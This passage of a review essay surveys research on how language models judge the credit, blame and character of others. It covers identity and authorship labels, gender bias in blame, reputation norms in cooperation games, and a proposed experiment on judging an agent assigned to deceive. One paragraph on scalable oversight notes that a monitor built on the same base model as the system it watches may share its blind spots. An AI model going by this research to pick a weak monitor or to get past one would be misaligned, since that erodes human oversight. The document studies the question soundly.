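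A small sales experiment suggests that disagreement between actor and reviewer can reduce profit. Qwen3-4B played a seller that negotiated with a tougher QwQ-32B buyer over about 80 items. Its total profit was $157 with no reflection between rounds and $164 when it reflected alone. When it debated with a reviewer over who was responsible for the last result, profit fell to $135, which the researchers attribute to indecision. When both seller and reviewer used three-part reasoning, profit was $168. The gap between the best two methods is five cents an item, too small to show that one is better.

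### Credit and blame between partners

The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark covers only failures, and its actors had not really acted. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, from November 2026, covers both successes and failures, which its agents produced together in a game. It compares 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, with 764 people who had played the same game. Two partners each chose a position from 1 to 9, and the higher the midpoint of their choices, the more they could win and the more likely a predator was to catch them. After each round, both partners stated what share of the credit or blame was their own.

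Both groups claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. The average gap was 8 percentage points for people and 3 for agents. This is a self-serving bias, since it compares two judgements by the same actor. But each partner's answer also implies a judgement of the other. A player who accepts 30% of the blame has assigned 70% to the partner. The published averages therefore allow an approximate comparison of how actors judged themselves and how their partners judged them, in rounds where one had chosen a riskier position than the other:

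| Share assigned to the riskier partner | Humans | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, by its own estimate | 66% | 66% |
| Credit, by the safer partner's estimate | 53% | 57% |
| Blame, by its own estimate | 62% | 57% |
| Blame, by the safer partner's estimate | 70% | 57% |

After a failure, people showed the usual asymmetry in assigning blame. The riskier player accepted 62% of it, while the safer player assigned that player 70%. The agents agreed almost exactly on how to divide the blame. They disagreed only about credit, with each claiming more than the other gave it.

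The benchmark's results would suggest the opposite, since its asymmetry appeared in judgements of failures. The agents may agree partly because they tend to answer in the middle of the scale. They split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds and never took all of it, whereas people used the whole scale. The tasks also differ. A partner has a different role from an outside reviewer told to find faults, and dividing blame between two players is a different judgement from choosing whether to blame an agent or its circumstances.

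The agents' division can be unfair even if they agree on it. The riskier partner pushed the pair towards both the reward and the danger, so it should take more than half of the responsibility whether the outcome is good or bad. It arguably should also take a larger share of the blame than of the credit, because the safer partner's caution helped whenever the pair escaped. Instead, the riskier agents took 66% of the credit and 57% of the blame. People in the same position also took less blame than credit, but the difference was smaller.

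### The character of the judge

Reviewers in the same position may also disagree because they have different characters. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared how language models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. Judges were no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family.

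Garg is concerned with scalable oversight, the use of models to supervise other models that may be more capable. Earlier research found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. This might be a reason to build a monitor on the same base model as the system it watches, but such a monitor could also share that system's values and blind spots.

These results do not directly measure attribution, because they are scores for stories, not explanations of failures. They do suggest that when an actor and a reviewer run on different models, their verdicts could differ because of the models' characters as well as their positions, which complicates the comparison. The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark avoids this problem by using the same model in both positions.

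The two effects Garg separates would also affect reputations differently. A judge that favours its own kind gives some agents an advantage even when it reviews them all, while a merely strict judge that reviews everyone lowers every score without changing the ranking. But if a strict reviewer writes the notes on one agent and a lenient reviewer writes those on another, the first agent will have the worse reputation even if their work is equally good.

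## Identical work and conduct under different labels

Experiments on labels, unlike the Avalon games, keep the work or act the same and change only what the judge learns about its source. If the judgement changes consistently, the label caused the change, though the judge may still be right to treat the label as evidence.

### A style exercise with the names swapped

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. The judges, 556 people and 13 language models, read both versions and chose the one that better matched the style. Some judges saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names reversed, so that GPT-4's version appeared to be Queneau's.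 They chose GPT-4's version this often:

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Reversed minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The last row is the preference for text labelled human. It combines two changes, because reversing the names adds the human label to GPT-4's version and removes it from Queneau's. Among the models, GPT-4's version scored about 20 points lower with the correct names than with no labels, and about 15 points higher with the reversed names.

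Queneau's name carries prestige, so Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with other wordings. One pair of labels was "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human"; another was "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The preference was about as large each time. In a further experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's versions with versions written by each of the 14, and the preference for the text labelled human was 25.8 points. Judges changed their choice in 32.5% of cases when the names were swapped. These two figures imply that about 29% of choices moved towards the text labelled human and only 3% away from it, so random inconsistency explains little of the change.

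The models' reasons changed along with their choices. For a version in Cockney dialect, they chose GPT-4's text in 9 of 39 runs when it was correctly labeled and in 35 of 39 when it had the human label. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's version under its true label, while Claude Sonnet 4 called the same version "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not have caused the choices.

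A judge that can read both versions should need the author's name only for what the text doesn't show. But the models split almost evenly when they saw no names, which suggests that they found the versions hard to tell apart, and in a close contest a weak belief can decide the outcome. If a judge finds two texts equally good, thinks that human writers win 55% of such contests, and always picks the likelier winner, it will choose the text labelled human every time. A preference of 34 points is therefore compatible with a weak belief in favour of human writers. That belief would have been mistaken here, since people who saw no names slightly preferred GPT-4's versions.

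One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so judges could check whether each version followed the rule. Queneau's translated version contains no "e", and GPT-4's contains nine. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 runs when it had the human label, compared with 11 of 38 when it had the correct one. A judge who can check for the letter doesn't need the author's name, but language models of that period were poor at spotting individual letters, so they may have relied on the name instead. People showed the opposite pattern, choosing GPT-4's version 6 times out of 33 under the human label and 12 out of 31 under the correct one, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

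### Work labelled as the judge's own

Scores on a scale measure the size of a label's effect better than a choice between two texts does. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. The models wrote no prose, so a judge could not recognise an author's style. The same ten models first scored the selections from 1 to 7 without labels. Each model then scored pairs of selections it had rated about equally, one its own and one another model's.

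Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to the work labelled as their own. The label should not have affected the scores, because each judge had already rated the two selections alike when their source was hidden. The same leniency could explain some of the asymmetry in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark.

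Chae and colleagues avoided naming any model because a name brings a reputation with it. They describe earlier work in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. The judges in that work may have relied on what they had read about each company's models, which could be fair evidence of quality or an outdated opinion.

### Talent, effort, difficulty and luck

A score for quality does not explain how the work came to be good or bad. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, asked models for explanations. A typical prompt reports that Wei, who is Chinese, won a national maths competition, and offers four causes: high ability, high effort, an easy task or good luck. For a failure, the options are low ability, low effort, a difficult task or bad luck. By varying the person's name, gender, race, religion and nationality in 400 templates, the researchers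 produced about 140,000 prompts for three models. Their measure was:

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

Each p is the probability the model gives to that cause. A positive d means the model favours internal causes, and a negative d means it favours external ones. A group gets less credit if its successes have a lower d than the same successes by others, and more blame if its failures have a higher d than the same failures by others.

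Depending on the model and the kind of identity, between 78% and 89% of the tests on single individuals were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. However, each test compared one group's d with zero, not with another group's d. If a model gave everyone's success an 80% chance of coming from effort or ability, d would be 0.6 for every group, and all the tests could be significant despite the nonexistent difference between groups.

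The tests mainly show that each model tended to give one kind of explanation. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, cited difficulty and luck more often, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B cited effort more often. Within the Llama family, larger models gave more internal explanations. A high value of d need not reflect a judgement of character, because d adds effort to ability and effort is not a lasting quality. Someone who did too little work for one exam may work hard for the next. So although the Llama pattern resembles a correspondence bias that grows with size, it may not be one.

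Raj and colleagues conclude that the models gave marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. They mostly report the direction of the differences between groups rather than their size, and some of the differences do not fit this conclusion. For example, the models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. The answers also depended somewhat on grammar. When the researchers changed "X, a [nationality]" to "X, who is [nationality]", Llama-3.3-70B changed its choice in 1% to 20% of cases, depending on the nationality and the topic.

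A second design put two people in the same situation, with both succeeding or both failing, and measured how d changed from when each was alone. If two people fail the same exam, the exam is more likely to have been hard, so a fair observer should give more weight to external causes. When both people failed, all three models instead gave more weight to internal causes. When both succeeded, Aya and Llama again moved towards internal causes, while Qwen moved towards luck and an easy task. Raj and colleagues count Qwen's shift as undesirable because it takes credit away from both people, but the evidence supports a shift in that direction.

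The remaining design added a bystander, with or without a stated identity, who offered one of the four explanations. This tests whether a model's explanation depends on who else has offered one. It does not test the actor-observer asymmetry of the previous section, because the model was neither the actor nor the bystander. In one analysis, the bystander's identity affected the larger models more, but in another, for successes, it affected Aya most.

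Raj and colleagues acknowledge that none of the four causes can be called correct, because the prompts say so little. A label can also matter more in a short prompt than in a complete text. Nationality could be relevant to the maths competition, since a national contest in China has far more potential entrants than one in Greece and may take more ability to win. It is much harder to see how a person's religion could be evidence that they were lucky.

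### The same misconduct by a man and by a woman

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, examined blame directly. Their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour, such as diverting money from a shared business or taking credit for a colleague's work. Language models drafted each account with placeholders for the people, and other models checked it for hints of gender. A program then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The narrator describes their own misconduct and asks for an opinion on it. Ten models replied, and Gemini-3-Pro measured the wording of the replies. These are the average differences between replies to men and replies to women:

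| Measure | Intimate relationships | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning words | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more for men |
| Sympathetic or mitigating words | 1.3 fewer for men | 0.9 fewer for men |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 0.40 higher for men | 0.04 higher for men |
| Share of the reply spent empathising with the narrator | 9 points lower for men | 4 points lower for men |
| Share spent instructing or accusing | 14 points higher for men | 9 points higher for men |
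| Full blame placed on the narrator | 23 points higher for men | 6 points higher for men |

The scoring seems fairly reliable. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini-3-Pro as the scorer, the differences pointed the same way in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's gender also mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

In the accounts of intimate relationships, the partner's gender changed too, so the comparison is between a man mistreating a woman and a woman mistreating a man. Gender might be evidence of danger there, because men are stronger on average and the same shove from a man could do more harm. The severity scores fit this idea a little, since their gap was largest for minor violence. But the gap in full blame does not fit it, because it was 19 points for minor violence and 26 for invasions of privacy, where strength is irrelevant.

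In the public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changed. The models rated severity almost the same across genders, yet placed full blame on men more often. This is a stronger sign of bias, because the narrator had already described the act and gender adds little about the intent behind it. The gaps also tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious, perhaps because a serious act leaves less room for interpretation. All of these measures concern blame for one act rather than the narrator's character.

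Newer models differ in how gender affects their answers. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether abusing or torturing a person would be acceptable if it prevented a nuclear apocalypse, and varied the victim's gender. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.5 rated abusing a man 6.10 and abusing a woman 1.04. Three models showed no difference, but they gave every case the lowest or the highest possible score, so the scale could have hidden one. In another task, models guessed whether a girl or a boy had written a sentence, for example one about a favourite toy. Some models departed from the stereotype more often for feminine sentences, others for masculine ones, and five showed no clear difference.

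### Why an identity is not a role

A role usually comes with instructions and incentives, such as orders to deceive, and these change what an act reveals about the agent. An identity, such as being a woman or being French, normally brings no orders. If it is evidence at all, it is usually evidence of how common a disposition is in a group, which affects an observer's opinion of the agent before the act rather than what the act reveals.

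The earlier example of the evasive reply can show the difference. Suppose that one speaker has no label, another belongs to a group in which 60% of agents are deceptive, and a third is a saboteur chosen by lot:

| Speaker | Chance of being deceptive, before the reply | Effect of an evasive reply on the odds | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | Multiplied by 2.7 | 73% |
| Member of the group | 60% | Multiplied by 2.7 | 80% |
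| Saboteur | 50% | Multiplied by 1.3 | 57% |

An identity changes only the observer's initial estimate of the speaker, whereas a role changes only how strongly the reply counts as evidence. An identity also matters less as the observer learns more about the individual. If the unlabelled speaker and the group member each gave five frank replies, and each reply counted as separate evidence, the chance that they were deceptive would fall to 0.7% and 1.0% respectively. A role, however, changes the meaning of every new act for as long as the agent holds it.

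An experiment on gender and occupation shows how direct evidence can override a group label. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, and then learned that one of the two had performed surgery. In nearly all sessions, they estimated that no nurses perform surgery, which implies that whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, regardless of gender. Claude drew this conclusion in all 210 sessions where it had stated that assumption before making its estimates. When it had not, it typically put the probability that this person was the doctor at 95%.

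Both models also criticised the competence and morality of a person who had reasoned about gender and occupation the same way they had, and did so more strongly than people had in the original human study. A model can therefore disapprove of judging people by group and still use the group in its own estimates.

Identities can also bring pressures, for example when a state punishes its citizens for expressing an opinion. The identity then works partly like a role, and a fair observer should allow for the pressure. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a case in which a model wrongly applied an expectation based on identity. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements under different source labels. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was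 "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

DeepSeek Reasoner treated a nationality as if it were an assigned position and marked the statement down for departing from it. Someone who defends Taiwan's independence despite the pressure on Chinese authors probably means it, just as the would-be astronaut who admitted to loving company probably did, but the author's sincerity does not make the statement any more or less correct. Over the full set of statements, the label "a person from China" had a far smaller effect, lowering this model's agreement by 6.2 points compared with no label.

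The difference between identities and roles also affects the remedy. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that removing names from the messages in a debate made agents less inclined to defer to their peers or cling to their own earlier answers. A judge usually loses little when an author's name or gender is hidden in this way, but hiding an agent's orders to deceive would force the judge into role neglect.

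### Job titles on the same conversation

No published experiment appears to have changed only an agent's label in a finished transcript, for example from manager to reviewer or saboteur, and asked other models what that agent is like. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* also says it is unclear how roles affect the attribution of failure in teams.

The closest experiment tests the effect of authority. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had an agent called "General Public" and an agent with one of nine titles, including judge, supervisor and expert, discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. They changed only the title in the prompt. On one set of questions, a GPT-4o "General Public" agent's agreement with the supervisor's initial choice rose from 66% to 76% by the fourth turn. Its agreement with the judge's hardly changed (86%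 to 85%).

These conversations could develop differently, so a title could affect both what its holder said and how the other agent received it. Choi and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the conversation stayed identical and only the titles changed. They conclude that authority works mainly because agents with titles hold to their positions while ordinary agents are more flexible, not because ordinary agents actively conform. If so, a title works largely by changing how its holder behaves, as roles may have done in Avalon. However, they measured agreement about the writing and did not measure whether a title changed anyone's opinion of its holder's character.

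*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of labeling the sender of a debate message with a track record or a professional status. In all three models tested, the track record changed the reader's preferred answer more than professional status did. This order makes sense because past accuracy is direct evidence of reliability, while professional status is evidence only to the extent that accurate agents are more likely to receive it. Like the authority experiment, this one measured influence on an answer and did not ask for an opinion of the sender.

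## Refusing to help: when the same act should earn a different reputation

In most of the label experiments, the judge had little good reason to treat identical work differently, but theorists of cooperation study a case in which a judge should treat identical acts differently. A worker who refuses to cover a colleague's night shift seems selfish. But if the colleague keeps skipping shifts for selfish reasons, the same refusal seems fairer, and many theorists argue that it should not count against the worker at all.

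### A norm as four probabilities

The theory concerns indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Its standard model is the donation game. In each round, two players are paired at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can help, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b, or refuse, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. The two are unlikely to meet again, so the donor can't count on the recipient to repay the help. But observers see what the donor did and label the donor good or bad, and other players use that label when deciding whether to help the donor later.

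The observers' rule for assigning labels is a social norm. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, write a norm as four probabilities:

d = [d(G,C), d(G,D), d(B,C), d(B,D)]

The first letter gives the recipient's standing, good or bad. The second is C if the donor cooperated by helping and D if it defected by refusing. Each d is the probability that an observer then calls the donor good. Four norms come up often:

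| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who uses image scoring looks only at the act. Simple standing and stern judging both excuse a donor who refuses a bad recipient, but under stern judging, helping one is also wrong. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named stern judging in *Stern-Judging*, after the norm emerged in their model of natural selection.

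### What the excuse does for cooperation

Suppose that every player helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, that all observers share the same opinions, and that they assign the wrong label with probability μ. Let h be the share of players in good standing. Under image scoring, a donor can earn a good label in two ways. It can help a good recipient and get the correct label, or refuse a bad one and get the wrong label. Using the equations that Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, set out, the share settles where

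h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ

Under image scoring, the solution is h = 1/2, however small the error rate. Each donor's new label matches the recipient's, except when there is a mistake. A donor who refuses a player with an undeserved bad label therefore gets a bad label too, and nothing in the rule tends to restore good labels. Under simple standing, helping a good recipient and refusing a bad one both earn a good label, so a donor gets a bad label only by mistake and h = 1 − μ. With a 1% error rate, players help each other in 99% of encounters under simple standing and 50% under image scoring.

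Image scoring also gives donors a reason to help cheats. Suppose help gives the recipient b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the donor. Between one turn as donor and the next, a player is the recipient once on average, so a good label is worth one benefit, or 5. Helping a bad recipient raises the donor's chance of a good label from 1% to 99%, which is worth 0.98 × 5 = 4.9, more than the 1 the donor gives up. A self-interested donor would therefore help known cheats to protect its own reputation, and cheating would go unpunished. In *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, Okada (2020) calls the loss of reputation from refusing a cheat the scoring dilemma. Under simple standing, helping a cheat adds nothing to the donor's reputation, so the donor does better to refuse.

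In 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms, out of 4,096 candidates, that keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps a good reputation. The eight include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning.

A refusal to help is excused only if observers know about the recipient's bad reputation and agree with it. An observer who thinks well of the recipient sees the refusal as unprovoked and rates the donor lower. Okada warns that a justified punishment can damage the punisher's reputation if others do not understand its purpose.

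### How people judge the refusal

People only partly agree with the theorists. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) gave 600 people in Japan short scenarios, including the one about the night shift. Participants rated donors as good for helping, whoever the recipient was, and as bad for refusing a good recipient. Their ratings of donors who refused a bad recipient clustered in the middle of the scale, rather than forming the two peaks that would be expected if some participants had followed image scoring and others simple standing.

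In a later experiment that also varied the donor's earlier reputation, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, found that refusing to help a bad recipient left the donor's reputation unchanged, so good donors stayed good and neutral donors stayed neutral. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, had already proposed such a norm, called Staying, under which observers keep their existing judgement of anyone who deals with a badly reputed recipient. Under the probabilistic standard, an act that nearly everyone in the same position would perform should likewise have little effect on reputation.

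### Twenty-one models as observers

Pires and colleagues put language models in the observer's position. They gave 21 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 2, 43,200 short prompts each. A typical prompt named two people, gave the model's earlier opinion of the recipient as good or bad, and described the donor helping or refusing. The model then had to state its opinion of the donor in one word, "good" or "bad". The prompts varied the wording, the names and the kind of help. These are the percentages of "good" verdicts for seven of the models:

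| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100.0 | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1 | 0.0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 83.5 |

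The models largely agreed about good recipients but disagreed about bad ones. The difference between the last column and the second shows how far a recipient's bad standing excused a refusal. It was 80 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging, and about zero for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 2 7B, with a median of 34 points across all 21 models. Most of the models therefore took the circumstances into account, but to very different degrees. Within most model families, newer and larger versions excused the refusal more often.

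Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing to help a bad recipient when the prompt described a concrete need and its costs than when it mentioned only a vague request. This can be reasonable, since refusing money for food does more harm than refusing an unspecified favour. Changing the gender or region suggested by the names also changed the verdicts, by up to almost 10%, which is harder to defend.

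Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer because it had too little information, especially when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues excluded these replies, so its 62.1% covers only the cases it judged. Withholding a verdict is close to what people did in the Japanese experiments, but a choice between "good" and "bad" doesn't allow it.

To predict the effect on cooperation, the researchers simulated 100 players who all adopted one model's verdicts and tended to copy whichever strategy earned the most. A player could help everyone, help no one, or help only the good. When reputations were public and the benefit of help was five times its cost, players helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Simple standing does worse here than in the worked example, probably because players can now switch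 strategy. Under simple standing, players who help everyone keep a good reputation, and those who help no one can exploit them.

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which implies 50% to 75% cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B did best. But when each player kept a private opinion of the others, cooperation under its norm fell almost to zero, because players disagreed about who deserved to be refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which largely ignores the recipient, produced moderate cooperation in both conditions. These predictions assume that everyone consults the same model and accepts its judgments.

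Extra instructions changed the verdicts, sometimes in the wrong direction. When the prompt told Gemini 1.5 Pro that its verdict could affect others' choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, its approval of refusing a bad recipient fell from 70% to 44%. When reputations are public, disapproving of such refusals makes cheating more attractive. Asking the models what they would have done in the donor's place did not consistently make them more lenient. Phi-4 approved of refusing a bad recipient more often (84%, up from 53%), but Llama 3.1 8B approved of helping a good recipient less often (42%, down from 85%).

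### Newer models and larger groups

The trend towards excusing refusals may not have continued. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person game. Each player could pay into a pool that grew and was then shared equally. The models mostly approved of paying in and disapproved of holding back, whatever the other players' reputations. When the prompt added that the norm had to resist free riders and that holding back could be acceptable, the models excused holding back more often if both partners had bad reputations, but only in a minority of cases if just one did.

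Wei and colleagues show that stable cooperation in this game requires good players to hold back as soon as one partner is bad, and they conclude that the models are too forgiving. But holding back also hurts the innocent third player, which cannot happen in a two-player game. The models may be reluctant to hold back because of that harm rather than because they fail to notice the cheat.

An agent also has to take the excuse into account when it chooses how to act. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between agents, those with higher-order information about a partner's past cooperated slightly less than those with a simpler record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents passed on gossip in their own words, including a judgement of what they had seen, and cooperated more than agents that did not gossip.

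### Arbitrary groups and individual records

In the donation game, a bad label is supposed to reflect what the recipient has done, but a group label may have nothing to do with its members' behavior. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026), Chen tested how much such labels affect agents once they have experience of one another. Eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and logged what it gave and received. Each agent then made separate decisions with the labels or the log shown or hidden.

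The cost of giving made a large difference. In one version, the agent divided ten points between two others and could keep none. In the other, it could keep points for itself. The figures below are the points for the agent's own group minus the points for the other group. The last column comes from a scripted log in which both groups favoured their own members, but this particular insider had always been stingy to the agent and this particular outsider generous:

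| Model | Effect of label alone, giving is free | Effect of label alone, giving is costly | Added by ten rounds of history, giving is costly | Stingy insider against generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −4.0 |

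When giving left the agent with less, the label alone had little effect, and most of the favouritism came from history. When agents saw scripted logs in which everyone had shared equally, they hardly favoured either group. When the logs showed their own group favouring the other one, all 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group too. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen their group do and had no fixed loyalty to it. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism.

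Group labels mattered most with strangers. After ten rounds, most models favoured a newcomer from their own group over one from the other group, though neither had done anything yet. With familiar agents, an agent's own record could matter more than its group. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to a generous agent from the other group than to a stingy one from their own, while the four smallest did the opposite.

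These results weaken the claim that agents simply judge by label, but labels still affected some models' choices. The agents made the choice in the last column with the labels hidden, though the log still showed each agent's group. When Chen displayed the labels, GPT-4o switched from favouring the generous outsider by 1.3 points to favouring the stingy insider by 1.4. Several models, mostly older or smaller ones, also gave between 1 and 4.3 points more to a cheat from their own group than to one from the other group who had committed the same offence. The size of the history effect also depended on wording, and rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect in GPT-4.1 mini.

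Chen measured points rather than opinions of character, and the two can differ. If both groups favour their own members, an outsider who gives an agent little is doing what anyone in the outsider's group would do, so this is only weak evidence that the outsider is stingy by nature. A Blue agent could accurately describe a Gold agent as "generous to Gold, stingy to Blue" and still have no reason to think it less generous by nature than a Blue member.

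### A verdict on the act and an inference about the actor

The theory of indirect reciprocity supports conditional judgement, but not for the reason that an observer should allow for an assigned role. The recipient's standing changes whether the act was justified, whereas a role changes what the act reveals about character. A small example separates the two. Suppose that 40% of donors help only good recipients, 30% help everyone and 30% are selfish and help no one:

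| What the donor does | Chance that it is selfish | Verdict under simple standing | Verdict under stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | None | None |
| Helps a good recipient | 0% | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | 100% | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | 0% | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 43% | Good | Good |

Refusing to help a bad recipient earns approval under both norms, but it should make an observer slightly more suspicious that the donor is selfish, because selfish donors always refuse and some unselfish donors help. If nobody ever helped bad recipients, an observer would learn nothing from the refusal. Helping a bad recipient shows that the donor is not selfish, but it still earns a bad reputation under stern judging. The reputation and the inference about character can differ without either being a miscalculation, because theorists choose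 a norm for its effect on later behavior, while the inference is right or wrong according to the facts.

Likewise, the group could object to the evasive reply of A, the agent ordered to deceive, without concluding that A is deceptive by nature. Reasons for excusing an act therefore don't justify judging an agent's character to be worse because of its role, as may have happened in the Avalon notes.

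The study of models as observers does not separate judgements of the act from judgements of the person. The models had to give an opinion of the donor, so "bad" might mean that the refusal was wrong or that the donor is selfish. One prompt describes the recipient as a good or bad person, while another says only that the recipient's last act was good or bad. In a reply that Pires and colleagues print, Llama 2 13B concluded from Wei's single refusal to help Mei that Wei lacked compassion and might not be a good person.

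People's choices can also conflict with their opinions. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026), 604 people rated donors from 0 to 100. Donors who had refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who had refused a bad one, yet participants said they would be more willing to donate to the first group. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this, and the choices involved no real money.

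Keeping a separate record for each role is one way to avoid deciding which refusals are justified. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* models a game between challengers and defenders, in which a challenger looks only at how its opponent has behaved as a defender, so nobody has to judge whether the opponent's actions as a challenger were justified. This works because the challenger knows which role its opponent now holds. A loyal Avalon player choosing a team does not know the other players' roles, and so cannot tell which record to consult.

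## A test that would separate bias from reasonable inference

The theory of indirect reciprocity helps to decide when a refusal deserves an excuse, but not whether a judge has read an agent's character correctly. To test that, an experimenter has to keep the agent's conduct the same, change only its role, and work out how much the role should affect the judgment. In Ellawela's Avalon games, conduct and role changed together. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* used paired prompts that varied the judge's position but not the judged agent's role. The experiment proposed below would meet all three requirements by combining methods that other researchers have tried separately.

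### One transcript, four conditions

The judges read a short transcript in which one agent gives the evasive reply from the opening example, "I'd rather not commit to an answer until we know more." A coin toss before the round determined whether this agent was ordered to deceive the group or to cooperate with it, and every judge is told that the choice was random.

Each judge is a fresh run of a language model that took no part in the task. All the judges read the same words from the speaker, but they learn different things about its role:

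| Condition | What the judge learns | Fair probability that the speaker is deceptive by disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Role unknown | Only that a coin decided the orders | 63% |
| Role known beforehand | "Loyal" or "saboteur", before the transcript | 81% if loyal, 57% if saboteur |
| Role revealed afterwards | "Loyal" or "saboteur", after the transcript | 81% if loyal, 57% if saboteur |
| Placebo role | That the speaker also kept the time, or took the minutes | 63% |

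The percentages use the invented values from the earlier example of the evasive reply. Given that reply, a judge who doesn't know the speaker's role should think it 73% likely that the speaker was a saboteur. Its opinion should therefore be 0.73 × 57% + 0.27 × 81%, or about 63%. Whatever the numbers, a consistent judge's opinion when it doesn't know the role should be the average of its opinions for the two roles, weighted by how likely it thinks each role is.

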